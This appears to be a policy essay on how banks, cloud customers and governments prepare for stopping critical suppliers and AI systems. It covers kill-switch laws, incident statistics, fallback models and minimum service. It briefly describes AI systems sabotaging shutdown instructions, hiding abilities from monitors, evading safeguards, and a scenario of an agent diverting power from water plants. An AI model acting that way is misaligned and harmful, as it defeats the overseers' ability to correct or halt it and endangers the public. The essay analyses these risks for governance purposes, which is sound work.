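Companies have to test their exit plans "sufficiently", which gives them wide discretion over how they do it. A bank could simply hold a meeting to check the phone numbers in its plan. It would learn much more by loading a month of data onto another supplier's system and running the same payments there. The rules for continuity plans are stricter. In a technical standard, the European Union (2024) requires tests based on severe but plausible scenarios, including tests of services from outside suppliers.

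Early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found exit strategies that were untested and too generic, according to Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)*. Orbiq offers a template meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in the finding. The finding is still plausible, because banks can write a plan once and file it, while a realistic test takes engineers away from other work.

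In Britain, the PRA's *SS2/21* sets out what the regulator expects of banks and insurers that rely on outside suppliers. They had until 31 March 2022 to comply, according to Forvis Mazars' *PRA*. For important suppliers, they need a plan for an orderly departure and another for a "stressed exit", which means leaving in a crisis, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. They must also test their stressed exit plans, according to *Banking on resilience* by the trade body techUK. The PRA lets each company choose how to leave as long as its important services continue. For each of these services, the company also sets an "impact tolerance", which is close to the tolerable outage *T*.

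The PRA suggests escrow as one way to keep a service running, in a passage quoted by NCC Group, which sells escrow services. Under escrow, an independent company holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails.

TSB's failed 2018 migration predates these rules, but it led to the best-known British penalties for poor control of a supplier. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB properly supervised SABIS, which ran its new platform. Personal fines give managers a reason to check that a supplier is ready before they depend on it.

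The British and EU rules deal mainly with suppliers that fail or fall out with a customer, and work less well when the software itself is dangerous. Suppose a bank needs five months to move its payments to another supplier and can go only one day without making payments. If the bank and its supplier quarrel over price, a contract that keeps the supplier working for a year gives the bank enough time. But if the supplier's program is sending money to the wrong accounts, the bank can't keep using it during the transition period, and a copy from escrow would have the same fault. The bank needs a different way to send urgent payments that it can start within a day.

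### The right to change cloud provider

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 and gives cloud customers in all sectors a right to switch providers. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to help the customer move while keeping the service running. If it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

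Providers of basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results from a new provider. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. But the Act gives customers a right to switch without placing any duty on them, so nobody has to test a switch in advance.

The Act also leaves customers to pay for rewriting any software they built on one supplier's special services. It therefore makes planned replacement cheaper but does little for a hospital that loses its cloud provider overnight.

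### What the law provides for stopping AI

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, treaties and company policies, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may run again. South Korea's law on emergency shutdowns applies only when a government agency requests one.

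These figures understate what governments can do. The survey covers instruments written for AI governance, but officials can also use export controls, court orders and safety rules for particular industries. In 2019 US aviation regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes involving its flight-control software. They could act on preliminary evidence because they already had clear authority over aircraft.

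#### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules separately to the other 1,400. Perez settled the models' disagreements by a procedure fixed beforehand and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

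| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private organisation | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of cases, though this figure includes systems that their owners later withdrew. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping centre and continued its patrol. The shopping centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

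In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if the necessary authority or technology had been in place. Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126. But technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted autonomously, such as vehicles and robots.

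Some of these judgements are uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and corrected five. A database of reported harms is also less likely to include quiet, successful stops.

The 80% share attributed to missing authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, even though platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. The 506 legal gaps include 236 cases of harm from information. If all 236 were classified as technical gaps instead, the share would fall to 43%.

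Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle, which counts against the claim that nobody can technically stop such systems. But the coding did not compare the harm of stopping a system with the harm of leaving it running, and most of the incidents involved problems like deepfakes and biased classification. Few people would suffer if a deepfake tool went offline, so the study offers little guidance for a hospital that depends on AI.

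#### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in critical infrastructure, to have a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The provider must build it, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people to oversee the system. If that organisation has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

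Perez objects that the Act does not specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. It also does not define "safe state". A program that sorts job applications can safely be switched off, but suddenly stopping one that controls pressure in a chemical plant could cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. In a hospital, a safe stop might mean that a drug pump keeps delivering its last approved dose until a nurse takes over.

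#### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied mainly to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", ending the model's training and stopping every copy they controlled, and to write down in advance when they would do so. During a shutdown, they would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

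Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The objection also matters for shutdowns, because the harm from shutting down a model depends on who uses it rather than on what it cost to train. A developer may not know which hospitals use its model through another company's product, so it could only roughly judge how much disruption a shutdown would cause.

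### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, provided the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million.

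The secretary could issue an emergency order only after a listed incident had occurred. The list includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitor
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended

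The bill grants a narrower power than its title suggests. It excludes incidents during structured testing, yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in that prompted it began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The list also leaves out methods for getting around a model's safeguards, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June 2026 order either.

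The bill requires the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules on what companies must be able to do, but not when ordering a shutdown. In writing the rules, the secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An emergency order only has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The secretary might read this as including the effect on hospitals, but does not have to. SB 1047, by contrast, had the developer consider the risk of disruption at the moment of the shutdown.

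Under the bill, a company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have another five days to reply. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first appeal was decided, and longer if the company had to go to court. Only the company could use this appeal, so a hospital that lost its model could not. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

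Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer calls misuse far more likely and warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The objection about speed is strong for attacks that last minutes but weaker for a model that stays dangerous for weeks. It is also weaker against the duty to build shutdown controls, because a company could use them without waiting for an order.

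At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They will probably have to, because only a month is left and the president dislikes anything that could hold back the industry. The Republican congressman Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

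As a customer, a state can also put shutdown requirements in its contracts without waiting for Congress. In September, Oregon's governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for the state's AI purchases and to consider a kill switch for certain systems.

### Keeping a weaker model ready

Under a proposal called safe fallback, AI providers would have to keep a weaker but more trustworthy model ready for each important use. If a provider learned that copies of its newest model were helping attackers, for example, it would warn customers who used the model for cyber defence and send their requests to an older one. The customers would bring in human experts to watch more closely until the provider repaired the new model. The provider and its customers would have rehearsed this. The argument for making it a legal duty is that hospitals must have backup generators for the same reason, and that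 a provider has too little to gain from preparing voluntarily.

Anthropic did part of this in June 2026, when it sent new requests for Fable to Opus 4.8. The provider may spend little on extra hardware, because withdrawing a model frees the processors it ran on. But loading the older model onto those processors takes time, so the provider needs to have some machines already running it for customers who cannot wait.

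Customers also have to prepare for a withdrawal. A hospital that summarises 500 doctors' letters a week could send 25 of them through the fallback model as well. At four minutes per summary, a doctor would spend 100 minutes a week checking them. If the fallback model missed one allergy per 100 letters, the hospital would find about 13 errors a year, enough to give staff some idea of where the model goes wrong.

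A fallback can help a lot even if it is much worse than the model it replaces. In the benefits office, eight clerks handle 900 claims a day with a model and 300 without one. If a weaker model lets them finish a claim in six minutes instead of four, they can handle 600. The backlog then grows by 300 claims a day instead of 600.

#### Wrongful stops

A fallback also changes how much evidence an official needs. If a stop costs *C* and would prevent harm *H* if the danger is real, it is worth ordering when the probability of danger *p* is high enough:

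*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If the harm *H* is €500 million and a stop without a fallback costs €50 million, the official should order the stop when the danger is more than 10% likely. If a fallback cuts the cost to €10 million, the threshold falls to 2%.

At that threshold, 49 of every 50 stops would prove unnecessary. The stops would still break even on average, because 50 of them at €10 million each cost as much as the one disaster they prevent. But an official who has ordered 20 stops without finding any danger may lose the job before ordering one that is needed. Newman would therefore give the decision to an independent body with clear criteria, like the officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course.

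If withdrawals cost less, a government could also be tempted to order one against a company it dislikes. Having orders expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them would limit this. Compensating customers from public funds would make wrongful withdrawals less harmful, but customers would have less reason to prepare if it covered every loss.

#### A fallback with the same flaw

A fallback model does not solve the problem if it has the same weakness as the model it replaces. An older model from the same company may have learned from much of the same data and so have the same weakness. For example, switching Fable's customers to any of the eight other models Anthropic tested in June would have kept services running but left the same attack possible.

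The right fallback depends on where the flaw comes from. The previous version will do if the latest update introduced the flaw, but customers need another supplier's model if the company's whole range has it. When somebody has reported a specific way around the safeguards, the provider can often check within minutes whether the fallback has the same flaw by trying the method on it. This check does not work if the danger is that the model hides its behaviour, because the older model might hide its behaviour too.

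### Minimum service without AI

If all models share a flaw, the fallback has to work without AI. Perez argues that the law should prepare for stops that fail or come too late, and proposes redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which need days to return to full capacity, and people have no other water in the meantime.

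A duty of minimum service would require the water company to keep enough drinking water flowing during such an interruption. This duty makes more sense for the water company than for the AI provider, which does not know how much water is in the tanks. A regulator could set the longest tolerable outage for each function, and the company would have to show in a drill that it can restore minimum service within that time.

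The burden of staying ready depends on how much of the work is urgent. The benefits office can handle its urgent claims without AI or extra staff, but its clerks have to stay in practice. If the office worked without AI for one day a month, it would fall behind by 600 claims, or about 3% of the month's work. A water company might have to pay for larger tanks as well as training.

Newman would go further and keep advanced AI out of critical systems, because anyone relying on it should expect it to be shut down. This would avoid the problem but give up the benefits of using AI there. The US military was already using Claude in a war in 2026. A duty of minimum service lets organisations use AI while limiting what they lose when it stops. The duty would also limit the damage from a wrongful order, though people with less urgent claims would still have to wait.

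People working by hand do not share a model's flaws, but they may still rely on its output. If the model has been recording the wrong income for some claimants, clerks who copy the figure from the file will repeat the mistake. They may also use the model without realising it, because the translation tool or the telephone system runs on it. The office can find such dependencies by blocking all connections to AI providers during the drill and seeing what else stops working.
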